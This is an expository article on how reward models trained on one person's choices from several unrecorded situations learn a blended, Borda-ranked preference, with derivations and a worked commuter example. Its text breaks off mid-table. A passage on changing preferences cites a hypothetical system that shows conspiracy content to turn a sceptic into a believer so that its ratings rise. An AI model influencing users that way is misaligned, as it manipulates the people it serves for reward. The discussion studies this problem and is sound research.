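# Within-Person Context Mixing in Reward Models

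## Reward models and the situation missing from the data

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to an AI system's output, such as a chatbot's answer to a question. Developers fit it to human choices between pairs of outputs, then use its scores to train the chatbot or to pick the best of several answers. This method treats the choices as noisy signs of one fixed ranking, but people's preferences vary with the situation. Someone who wants a two-line answer on a train may want a two-page answer at a desk, and the usual record of a choice doesn't include the situation. Within-person context mixing is the training of a reward model on one person's choices from several situations without any indication of which situation each choice came from. The model then fits a blend of that person's preferences, which may not match what they want in any of the situations.

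Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Its role is to teach style and other preferences that are hard to write down as rules. A person's situation is most likely to matter for these preferences. Being on a train doesn't change the correct answer to a sum, for example, but it may change how long an explanation the person wants.

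### From comparisons to scores

Reward models learn from pairwise comparisons, each a recorded choice between two outputs for the same prompt. Some comparisons come from paid annotators and some from ordinary users, whom a product occasionally shows two answers side by side. Developers prefer comparisons to example answers written by people because, as Lambert notes, people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. However, a choice carries little information, because the chosen answer need only be better than the other, and both may be wrong. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the person prefers the chosen answer (early work at the AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale), but developers commonly reduce the reply to a win or loss before training.

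To turn wins and losses into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, a) for the score of output a on prompt x. The chance that a person chooses a over b is then

P(a over b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, two points to 88% and three points to 95%. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change them.

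Training adjusts the model so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), which is large when the model scores the rejected output higher. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Lambert explains that the scorer is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its final internal state into a single number. An earlier paper, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), fitted a reward function in this way to people's choices between short clips of behaviour, allowing for a constant rate of human error.

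The formula models human values as a single number with logistic noise. *From Approximation to Emergence* presents this as a convenient approximation to a more complex process, which seems right. But the formula treats all inconsistency as noise. If a person chooses a over b three times in four, it gives a score gap of about 1.1, regardless of why they chose b the other time.

### How the scores steer a system

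The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling: the system generates N answers, scores them all and returns the highest. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the language model itself. It adjusts the model to produce outputs with high scores, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started from, called the reference model. The penalty is a coefficient β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the known solution to this problem. If π₀(a | x) is the probability that the reference model produces a, the ideal optimised model produces it with probability

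π(a | x) = π₀(a | x) · exp(r(x, a) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. A small β makes the result very sensitive to the scores. When β is 1, a one-point lead multiplies an output's odds against its rival by about 2.7; when β is 0.1, the same lead multiplies them by about 22,000. An error in the scores that looks minor in the reward model can therefore decide what the finished system does.

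Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. Solving the equation above for the reward gives

r(x, a) = β log(π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends on the prompt and not on the output, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of b from the reward of a. Substituting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula leaves a loss that contains only the language model's own probabilities:

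−log σ(β log(π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)) − β log(π(b | x) / π₀(b | x))),

with a the chosen output and b the rejected one. Developers can minimise this directly, with no reinforcement learning at all. The language model then contains an implicit reward function, namely β times the logarithm of how much more probable an output has become. DPO is thus no escape from a missing situation. It takes the same records (a prompt, a winner and a loser) and rests on the same assumption about how people choose.

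### Hidden context

The usual justification for a single score is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that one utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences obey a few axioms. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert argues that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF, partly because preferences depend on context. Context dependence alone need not rule out a utility function, since a person can have a consistent one over combinations of answer and situation. The problem arises when the function leaves out the situation and scores only the answer.

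Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give this trouble a general form. They define hidden context as anything that affects a person's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Utility becomes u(a, z), where a is the output and z the hidden variable, which follows some probability distribution. In their basic definition a person with a given z always picks the output with the higher utility and tosses a coin for ties. Averaging over z yields the choice frequencies in the data. Ordinary noise can itself be part of z, as a random error on each utility. If one keeps the Bradley–Terry noise separate and lets z stand for the rest, the chance of seeing a chosen over b is

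p(a, b) = E_z[σ(u(a, z) − u(b, z))],

where E_z means the average over z. The reward model has to account for these averages with one score per output, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in general it does not recover average utility but ranks outputs by a voting rule, the Borda count.

Their z can be almost anything, including the annotator's identity, the day of the week, or the instructions. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, for example, annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and a model trained on both together has no input that distinguishes them.

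For the present subject one division of z matters most. Let h be the person and s the situation in which that person chooses. The frequency in a dataset with many people is then an average inside an average:

P(a over b | x) = E_h[ E_s[ P(a over b | x, h, s) ] ],

where the inner average runs over the situations of person h. Between-person disagreement is variation in h, with different people preferring different outputs. Within-person context mixing concerns the inner average, and it would remain in a dataset that contained only one person.

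Most published work is about the outer average. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, imagine a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that always gives the majority's answer leaves 49% of users unhappy. Their method requires an anonymous rater ID in each record so that the model can estimate P(a over b | x, h), but this is still an average over the situations rater h happened to be in. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses a similar example, in which user A prefers a formal reply, user B prefers a casual one, and the shared model scores the two about equally. If one person holds both preferences, formal for a letter to a client and casual for a message to a friend, the model again scores the replies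 about equally, and a rater ID can't separate the two preferences.

The definition of a situation is partly a matter of choice. *CUPID* (2025), a benchmark with synthetic users, ties preferences to factors that include the people involved, the place, the tool, the activity and the time. *PairPref* (2026) isolates the situation more strictly. Each test item keeps one lasting preference and one request fixed, and compares a situation where the preference should guide the answer with one where the assistant should set it aside. *PairPref* therefore treats the preference as constant and its relevance as variable. For a reward model, this is equivalent to saying that the preference itself changes, because the best reply depends on s either way.

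Some inconsistencies in a person's choices have causes other than a situation in this sense. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on survey research to argue that annotators sometimes have no preference and answer because the task requires it. At other times they form a preference on the spot, influenced by the wording of the question or the order of the options. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. But the same 75% could come from a firm preference for A in three situations out of four and an equally firm preference for B in the fourth. Formally, the order of the options and the commute are both hidden variables, but an assistant should adapt only to the commute.

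### When the prompt reveals the situation

Whether a situation is hidden from a reward model depends on what the model receives as input. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) treats a prompt as a partial specification of what the user intends. An annotator infers the rest, so each prompt has a probability distribution over possible intents, and extra text can narrow that distribution or reverse which answer is preferred. The same reasoning applies to one person's situations. If a commuter writes that her stop is next and she needs the gist, her situation is clear from the prompt, and an ordinary reward model can learn that such prompts call for short answers. If the only clue is that she drops her capitals when typing on a phone, the commute is more probable but still uncertain. If she types the same question on the commute and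 elsewhere, the prompt provides no evidence of which situation she is in.

The situation therefore matters only if it still changes the person's choice when the prompt, including any earlier turns of the conversation that the model receives, is held fixed. Many circumstances do not. The weather, for example, may differ at every choice without affecting any of them. A bad mood that lowered the utility of every answer by the same amount would also have no effect on the choice, because the formula uses only differences between utilities.

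### What preference logs contain

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes an HH-RLHF record as a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. The standard loss requires only these items, which include neither h nor s.

Logs from public use are richer, but their fields vary between releases. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote. In its first large release, LMSYS (2023), the group behind the site, published 33,000 conversations with the vote, the model names, the detected language, an anonymised user ID and a timestamp. Researchers can use the ID to collect one person's votes, and the timestamp gives at least a clue to the situation. Two years later, LMArena (2025), the site's successor, released 140,000 conversations. Its list of key fields includes a session ID, each vote's position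 in its session, the full conversation and category tags such as mathematics or creative writing, but no user ID or timestamp. LMArena assumes that the votes in one session generally come from a single user continuing on a single topic, so the session is a rough stand-in for a situation. Researchers cannot use the session ID to follow a user from one session to the next, and around 70% of the votes are the first in their session.

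Datasets built to study disagreement record more about each annotator. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected 233,319 comparisons from annotators in five countries, with many conversations per annotator and a written explanation for 44% of the choices. An explanation might mention a situation, but they designed the dataset to capture differences between people. Another difficulty is that paid annotators are at work and judge on behalf of an imagined user. Lambert lists how that workplace affects the data among the field's open questions.

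A developer may leave some logged fields out of the reward model's training data. If the developer trains only on prompts and the chosen and rejected responses, a logged timestamp has no effect on the model.

### The commuter example

This invented example illustrates these definitions. A person asks an assistant the same question in the same words, half the time on a commute and half the time at a desk. The assistant can give a short, medium or long answer. The person's utilities are as follows.

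| Situation | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commute | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Desk | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Within each situation, the person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, with these utilities as the scores. The assistant offers two of the three answers at a time, and every pair comes up equally often in both situations. On the commute, the short answer scores one point higher than the medium one, so the person picks the short one 73% of the time. The other figures follow in the same way.

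| Choice | On the commute | At the desk |
|---|---|---|
| Short over medium | 73% | 12% |
| Short over long | 95% | 5% |
| Medium over long | 88% | 27% |

The log contains only the question, the two answers and the winner. Adding a rater ID or the prompt would not help, because there is one rater and the prompt never varies. The rater picks the short answer about nineteen times in twenty on the commute and the long answer just as often at the desk. In the log, the short answer wins half of the comparisons between short and long, as it would if the rater did not care about length.

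## How far one person's preferences change with the situation

The person in the commuter example prefers opposite kinds of answers on the train and at the desk. Most of the evidence on how often real people change that much comes from outside AI. Personality psychologists, economists, neuroscientists and builders of shopping recommenders have all studied how one person varies, but not by observing that person choose between two chatbot answers, so their results apply to reward models only by analogy.

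### Behaviour by the hour and by the week

For decades psychologists argued about whether people's behaviour comes from lasting traits or from the situation they are in. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) describes a way to measure both. Several times a day for a few weeks, participants use a handheld device to rate their current behaviour from 1 to 7 on each of five traits, including extraversion and conscientiousness. The researcher then compares the variation in a typical person's ratings with the variation between people's averages. In several studies, Fleeson found more variation within the typical person than between people. A person's behaviour varied about as much as their emotions did.

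This matters more because people don't all shift together. The most talkative person at a party may not be the most talkative in a seminar. Earlier studies that compared the same people in two situations found correlations no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4. But when Fleeson averaged each person's ratings over a week, one week's averages correlated at about 0.9 with another's.

The low and high correlations are compatible. Suppose that 20% of the variance in single ratings comes from lasting differences between people, and that the rest varies independently from one rating to the next. Two averages of k ratings each should then correlate at

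0.2k / (1 + 0.2(k − 1)).

The reliability of a single rating is 0.2, and the reliability of an average of 35 ratings (five a day for a week) is 0.90. Averaging cancels out the variation between moments and leaves the person's usual level. A summary of one person's past choices could be just as stable and still poorly reflect what the person wanted at most of the moments when they chose.

The estimate that 20% of variance lies between people is realistic for some studies and too low for others. *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality States?* followed more than 900 people for six days, and *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality* reports a between-person share of 16% for extraversion and 26% for neuroticism and agreeableness. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites earlier estimates of 18% to 33%. Among older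 adults, however, *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* found 31% to 55% for behaviours and 54% to 67% for experiences. The share depends on whom researchers study and what they ask. The wording of the rating scale also matters, since an item such as "quiet – talkative" probably picks up more momentary change than "distrustful – trusting".

These percentages also overstate the effect of situations, because the variance within a person includes any error in a single rating. Fleeson only presumes that the variation comes from people adapting to circumstances. And the ratings describe what people did, not which answer they would choose. Someone who talks less in a seminar than at a party may want the same kind of chatbot answer in both places.

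### Separating lasting tastes from passing ones

Economists have a model of choice that gives random error a term of its own. In the logit model, a person picks the option with the highest utility, which is the sum of a part that depends on the option's features and a random error. With two options this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The mixed logit model adds that people give the features different weights. According to Krueger, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Bayesian Inference for Mixed Logit Models*, the standard practice is to let the weights differ between people but hold them fixed across one person's choices. They study a version without that restriction, in which person n's weights on occasion t are

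β_nt = μ_n + γ_nt.

Here μ_n is the person's usual set of weights and γ_nt is the departure from it on occasion t. Both follow normal distributions. For a single feature, let σ_B² be the variance of μ_n across people and σ_W² the variance of γ_nt within a person. The share of taste variation that lies between people is then σ_B² / (σ_B² + σ_W²). This share corresponds to the psychologists' percentages, except that it excludes random error.

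An analyst can tell changing tastes from random error because they produce different patterns of choice. Suppose that length is the only feature and that two answers differ in length by d. If the person's weight on length shifts by γ, the utility gap changes by γd, which grows with d, while the random error has the same typical size for every pair. Someone with a steady preference for short answers therefore chooses more consistently as d grows, but someone whose preference depends on the situation may not. In the commuter's log, for instance, the choices split evenly on the pair that differs most in length.

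Krueger and colleagues tested their estimation method on simulated choices with variances they had set. It ran 2.8 to 17.7 times faster than two established methods, with comparable or better accuracy. When they wrote the same model in a slightly different form, however, their method severely underestimated the differences between people. The test shows that analysts can separate the two kinds of variation, but because the data were artificial, it doesn't show how large each is among real people. The model also draws a new γ for every choice, whereas a situation such as a commute can last for several choices and recur the next morning.

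### Mice that switch goals

Research on animals offers a closer parallel to reward modelling because it uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour much as a reward model infers scores from choices. This approach traditionally assumes that the reward function stays the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. Its method, SWIRL, treats a long recording as a series of stretches, each with its own hidden mode and reward function, and infers when the switches happen.

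Ke and colleagues applied their method to recordings of ten thirsty mice that had spent seven hours in a dark maze with 127 nodes. One end node supplied water, at most once every 90 seconds. They cut the recordings into 238 sequences of 500 steps, fitted their models to 80% of them and measured how well each model predicted the rest. Three modes worked best, and predicted the mice's movements better than a single reward function did. One mode rewarded reaching the water, another returning to the entrance, and the third exploring. The method was not given the location of the water or the entrance. In the exploring mode, a mouse at the water port gained more from leaving (1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1) than from staying (0.4), which makes sense when the port has just supplied water and can't supply more yet.

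The switches occur within single sequences, so the variation is within an animal. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) found a similar pattern in mice choosing between two options, where the better option changed from time to time. At the start of each new block of trials, the inferred probability that a mouse was exploiting what it knew fell, and the probabilities of two exploratory intentions rose.

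Inferred modes can also be artefacts. Ke and colleagues ran SWIRL on a simulated agent in a small grid, where they knew both true reward functions. Only the full version recovered them accurately. In that version, the chance of switching between reward functions depends on the agent's location, and the reward depends on the previous location as well as the current one. In the maze, simpler versions produced many rapid switches, as well as stretches classed as "water" in which the mouse never visited the water. If several reward functions fit behaviour better than one, that is good evidence against a single fixed reward, but weaker evidence that the particular modes are real.

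A single reward function that took thirst and recent drinking as inputs might also predict the mice's behaviour without any switching, just as one utility function describes the commuter once the situation is an input. The mouse results show that a single reward function without such inputs predicts an individual's behaviour worse, even when that individual is observed continuously for a long time.

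### Shoppers and users of AI systems

Kang and Lee (2026), in *Multi-TAP*, used online shopping records to test whether someone who buys expensive items in one category also does so in another. In each category, they divided the items into thirds by price and labelled each user low, medium or high according to the average price level of the items they had interacted with. They then calculated what fraction of users with a given label in one category had the same label in a second. For several pairs of electronics categories, such as car equipment and GPS devices, the fraction fell to about 31%.

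If each label covered a third of users, chance would give about 33%, so for these pairs a person's price level in one category barely predicts their level in the other. However, these pairs are at the low end of the results, and someone who has bought only one or two items in a category may get an unreliable label, which would also push the fraction towards chance. This case also differs from the commuter's problem because the shop can observe which category a person is browsing, just as a reward model's input shows whether the prompt asks for code or a poem. Kang and Lee's finding is evidence that one person's preferences vary with context, in a case where that context is available to the model.

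Studies of AI users mostly measure disagreement between people. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked language models separately for each of the 115 Chatbot Arena visitors who had cast at least 25 votes in an early release of the site's data. The average correlation between a visitor's ranking and the overall ranking was only 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores. It was 0.43 with Elo ratings, a chess system that updates scores after each contest. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking suits most individuals badly.

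Part of the gap is probably noise. With 20 models and 25 votes, each model appears in two or three comparisons on average, which is too few to rank them reliably. The two methods also give very different answers from the same votes, which suggests noise too. More importantly here, the study compares each visitor's votes with the crowd's, not with their own votes in other situations, so a low correlation could come from stable personal tastes, changing situations or too few votes.

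Other researchers assert that situations matter to AI users but don't measure by how much. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that the same user may want different responses when casually exploring a topic than when making a critical decision, and that no static preference model can capture this. The best empirical support concerns when an assistant should speak up. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, cite studies of phone notifications and smart speakers in which how much people welcomed an interruption depended on what they were doing and who was with them. In their own experiment, with 1,000 simulated users and 34 real ones, the real users reported more satisfaction and trust as the assistant adapted to them over several sessions. This supports adapting to a person, but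 it doesn't separate the person's lasting tastes from the situation they were in.

### Situation, error or no opinion

Suppose a log shows that someone chose a short answer on Monday and a long answer to the same question on Tuesday. Their situation may have changed in a way that called for a different answer. They may have wanted the same thing both days and made a mistake, or found the two answers nearly equal. Or they may have had no opinion about length until they had to choose in the interface.

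The last possibility has a long history in survey research. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse in which people answered the same questions months apart, and their answers on several issues were close to random. They also cite work on preferences that people construct as they answer. For example, people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate", although the facts are identical.

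The researchers also looked for within-person variation in two AI training datasets in which people give scores out of 100. In PRISM people rate chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms they rate how harmful a prompt is. The researchers compared the scores that the same person gave to near-identical items. In PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in a fifth of 683 pairs. PluriHarms contained three pairs of prompts with the same meaning in different words. In 17% of the 281 cases where one annotator rated both prompts in a pair, the scores differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

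Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM where the prompt, the reply and the model were identical. In 25, they judged that the annotator had no real opinion. One annotator, for example, rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another 14, they judged that the annotator had constructed a preference on the spot. In one of these, an annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because neutrality seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like careless or confused rating, and only one looked like a real opinion that had not yet settled.

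These attributions are based on the content of the exchange. A greeting gives people little to have a preference about, so a changed score for "Hello" plausibly suggests that the annotator had none. The same inference is less secure for the role-model question, because the analysis doesn't consider the annotator's circumstances at either rating. Someone might value neutrality when preparing a lesson but find it annoying in an argument with a friend. The 44 cases were also selected for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't apply to repeated ratings in general.

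In PluriHarms, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. According to the abstract, this filtering also moved average ratings by over 13 points on the 100-point scale. In the analysis, however, 13.19 points is the difference between the average ratings of the steadier and less steady halves of annotators, with the steadier half rating prompts as more harmful. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less steady one would move the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

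Annotators who contradict themselves also lean towards lower harm ratings, so their inconsistency does not average out. But the 18.6% reflects which people are in the dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency within each person, then compared verdicts with and without certain people. The comparison does not show that anyone's situation had changed, or that a change of situation caused the inconsistency.

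If situations cause some of the inconsistency, filtering out inconsistent annotators would make matters worse. If the commuter were an annotator who repeatedly compared the short and long answers, two choices made in the same situation would disagree about 9% of the time, but two drawn at random from the mixed log would disagree half the time, as often as if the person chose at random. A developer who screened annotators for consistency without recording the situation would discard this person, whose preferences are strong and consistent within each situation. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the resulting reward model.

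### Impulse and considered choice

A situation can also change how much thought a person puts into a choice. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model a user as having an impulsive "system 1" and a deliberate "system 2", which may have different preferences. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) builds on their model. System 2 decides whether to engage with a recommended item, and system 1 determines how long the engagement lasts. The recommendation algorithm is designed to maximise total engagement time.

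In Shirali's main example, someone opens a music service at work to hear calm music. They are also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging but distracting, so the service has a reason to play those songs. When relaxing on another occasion, the same person may want to hear them. Shirali therefore assigns each user a "type" for the session, which represents their intention, and lets that type change between sessions. The example contains two separate problems. The person's considered preference changes between work and leisure, and while they are at work, their behaviour departs from a considered preference that stays the same.

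To correct the algorithm, the listener has to turn down music that they would partly enjoy. Say the singer holds their attention for ten songs on average and calm music for four. The service then gains more from recommending the singer unless the listener accepts those songs less than 40% of the time, because 40% of ten is four. By refusing, the listener gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that this works only for users who look far enough ahead, and that the others end up following the algorithm's objective. Users need much less foresight if they can send a small signal that takes some effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest. The results are theoretical and don't measure how often people are in this position.

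Pairwise comparisons have a similar problem. Shirali points out that training methods based on the Bradley–Terry model assume people's preferences are consistent. But a person may vote for the more flattering of two answers on an impulse they would disown an hour later. Votes made under time pressure are especially hard to interpret. A hurried person may choose the short answer because they need a short one, or because they didn't read the long one.

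### Preferences that change over time

A person moves back and forth between situations such as commuting and working at a desk, but other changes last. A beginner who becomes an expert may no longer want basic explanations, and their older choices are then out of date. A system can also cause lasting changes itself, which gives a developer another reason to be careful about which choices to satisfy.

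In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let a person's reward function depend on a "cognitive state" that may change over time, including in response to the system's actions. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He rates the first one −100, but seeing it makes him a believer, and he then rates each further one +100. A system that maximises the total of these ratings will convert him whenever the interaction lasts more than two steps. Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences avoids this if he starts as a sceptic, but if he starts as a believer, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories even if he would otherwise have lost interest.

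Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve. Each rule either rewards the system for influencing people in undesirable ways or is so restrictive that a system following it would do nothing in many settings. They suspect that no general definition of the best behaviour exists, but note that people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

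### Which choices should change the output

The commuter's and Bob's preferences both depend on their circumstances, but the commuter's case seems easy and Bob's hard. Let V(a, s′ | s) be the value that a person, judging from situation s, places on receiving output a in situation s′. Whether on the train or at the desk, the commuter can agree that a short answer is better on the train and a long one is better at the desk, so the best output for each s′ is the same whichever s they judge from. Bob's view of the best output for a given s′ changes with s. As a sceptic, he thinks the believer should see no conspiracy theories, and as a believer, he thinks the sceptic should see them. Carroll and colleagues call a case like Bob's normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single way of behaving is best by all the standards the person might come to hold.

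This suggests a test for whether a changed choice should lead to a different output. The change should recur when the situation does, which excludes slips and most answers given without an opinion. It should persist when the wording or the order of the options changes, which excludes the annotator's ratings of 100 for one reactor request and 0 for its paraphrase. And the person should accept the difference when judging from outside the situation. The commuter's preferences meet all three conditions. The music fan's long listening at work may well recur every day, but it fails the last condition because the fan's own aim at work is to hear something calm.

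One objection to the last condition is that people may judge badly from a distance. Someone at a desk can forget how hard it is to read a long answer on a crowded train, and may think they ought to want the thorough version. If so, the choice made in the situation is better evidence, because the person has the relevant facts in front of them. But the situation also brings the temptation that a considered judgement is meant to correct. Both points seem right, but they apply to different matters. The person on the train knows best how much time and attention they have, but they may be better able to judge whether a distracting song serves the purpose of the working day before the day starts.

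Some conflicts remain after this. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to disregard that and order some. Refusing respects a decision she made for this very situation, while complying respects her authority over her own life now, including her right to change her mind. Her earlier request deserves some weight, since otherwise nobody could use an assistant to keep a resolution, but it can't bind her forever. More data on Alice's choices would not settle how much weight it should have.

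When a developer pools a person's choices, the situations in which that person votes most often count the most, because each recorded comparison counts once. The developer usually doesn't intend this weighting. Suppose the commuter casts four votes at the desk for every one on the train. The short answer then beats the long one in only about 23% of recorded comparisons, even if the commuter reads most of their answers on the train.

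## What a pooled reward model learns

When the developer pools the commuter's choices, the reward model learns one score per answer, although the commuter has two sets of preferences. The training loss determines how the two are combined. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted scores rank outputs by their Borda count, which is an output's average chance of winning against the other outputs it might face. The Borda count is a voting rule, and most work on the theorem treats different people as the voters. When all the data come from one person, the voters are that person's situations, and each situation gets one vote per recorded comparison.

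### From win rates to a ranking

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short derivation that keeps track of which outputs the developer puts side by side. Fix one prompt, and suppose the developer draws the two outputs in each comparison independently, with D(a) the chance of drawing output a. As before, p(a, b) is the chance that a beats b, averaged over situations. An output drawn against itself counts as a tie. With unlimited data, the average training loss is

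L(r) = −Σ_a Σ_b D(a) D(b) p(a, b) log σ(r(a) − r(b)).

Suppose also that the model can give each output any score, whatever it gives the others. To find the best scores, differentiate with respect to the score of one output. The slope of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), and p(a, b) and p(b, a) sum to one, so the terms collapse to

∂L/∂r(a) = D(a) Σ_b D(b) [σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a, b)].

At the minimum this slope is zero for every output, which means that

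Σ_b D(b) σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b D(b) p(a, b).

The right-hand side is the Borda count of a, written B(a) below. The left-hand side is the overall win rate that the fitted model predicts for a. Training therefore matches each output's overall win rate, but not necessarily its win rate against each rival.

Let f(t) = Σ_b D(b) σ(t − r(b)), the predicted win rate of an output with score t. This function is the same for every output, and it rises as t rises. Since B(a) = f(r(a)), ranking outputs by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

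The fit always returns the Borda order. If a single Bradley–Terry model produced the choices, this is also the order of the utilities, and the fit loses nothing. The derivation uses only the choice frequencies, so it applies to a mixture of situations as well as a mixture of people. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) interprets the theorem this broadly, and lists situational factors, annotator type and marking criteria among the things the hidden variable could represent.

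Halpern and colleagues trace the win-rate equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments, and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the result for a loss with a small penalty on large scores. Without the penalty, an output that won every comparison would have no finite best score, because raising that score would always reduce the loss further.

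### Fitting the commuter's log

In the commuter's log, half of the choices come from each situation. Averaging the two gives the pooled rates.

| Comparison | On the commute | At the desk | Pooled log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium over short | 27% | 88% | 57.5% |
| Medium over long | 88% | 27% | 57.5% |
| Short over long | 95% | 5% | 50% |

The medium answer has the highest Borda count, and the short and long answers tie. A Bradley–Terry fit scores the short and long answers equally and the medium answer higher by log(0.575 / 0.425), or 0.30. The average utilities are 2 for the medium answer and 1.5 for each of the others. The fit therefore has the right order, but it shrinks the gap from 0.50 to 0.30.

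The fit predicts individual choices badly. A model that always picks the medium answer, and picks at random between short and long, is right 55.0% of the time over the three pairs. A model that is given the situation is right 85.5% of the time, and the remaining 14.5% is the person's own randomness. Most of the apparent noise in the pooled log therefore comes from leaving out the situation.

A developer could not detect this by comparing the model's predicted rates with the observed ones, because scores of 0, 0.30 and 0 reproduce all three pooled rates exactly. The same scores would fit a person who had a slight, steady preference for medium answers and hardly cared otherwise.

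The perfect match depends on the symmetry of the example. In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of medium over short plus those of short over long must equal those of medium over long. Here that is 0.30 + 0 = 0.30. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that some mixtures of Bradley–Terry models break this rule, and the commuter's log also breaks it when the shares are unequal. With four desk votes for every commute vote, the best fit misses each pooled rate by about 2.4 percentage points. This misfit is so small that a developer would need about 430 comparisons of each pair, all from one person and one question, for an even chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If each prompt has only one pair of answers, freely chosen scores can match any win rate.

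The ranking also depends on how much of the data each situation supplies. The medium answer's Borda count stays at 57.5% for any mix, because more commute votes help it against the long answer as much as they hurt it against the short one. The short answer's count rises from 8% when all votes come from the desk to 84% when all come from the commute. It overtakes the medium answer when the commute supplies about 65% of the data. By symmetry, the long answer ranks first once the desk supplies about 65%.

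Other ways of combining the same preferences would switch to the short answer at slightly different points. The short answer beats the medium one head-to-head once the commute's share passes 62.2%, but has the higher average utility only above 66.7%. At 63%, for example, the short answer beats both other answers head-to-head, but the pooled model still scores the medium one highest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out that Borda can fail to choose an option that wins all its head-to-head contests. Some developers would rank the short answer first without intending to, because, as Halpern and colleagues observe, many prominent systems reduce repeated votes on a pair to the majority verdict before fitting, which ranks outputs by how many head-to-head contests they win.

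For the commuter, Borda count and average utility disagree only when the commute's share is between 33% and 35% or between 65% and 67%. They can differ far more when the person cares much more in one situation than in another.

### Why strong preferences lose weight

Borda count averages over rivals and over situations, and the order of the two averages doesn't matter. Taking the rivals first gives

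B(a) = E_s[g_s(u(a, s))], where g_s(x) = Σ_b D(b) σ(x − u(b, s)).

Average utility is E_s[u(a, s)], so the only difference is the function g_s, which converts an output's utility in situation s into its chance of winning there. Siththaranjan and colleagues state the identity for a person who always picks the output with the higher utility. In that case, g_s(x) is the output's percentile in that situation, meaning the share of outputs with a utility below x (counting ties as half). If an output is already the best in a situation, its percentile there can't rise, however much more the person comes to value it.

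One of their proofs uses an example that can be read as one person in three situations, with noise-free choices.

| Share of the data | Output a | Output b | Output c |
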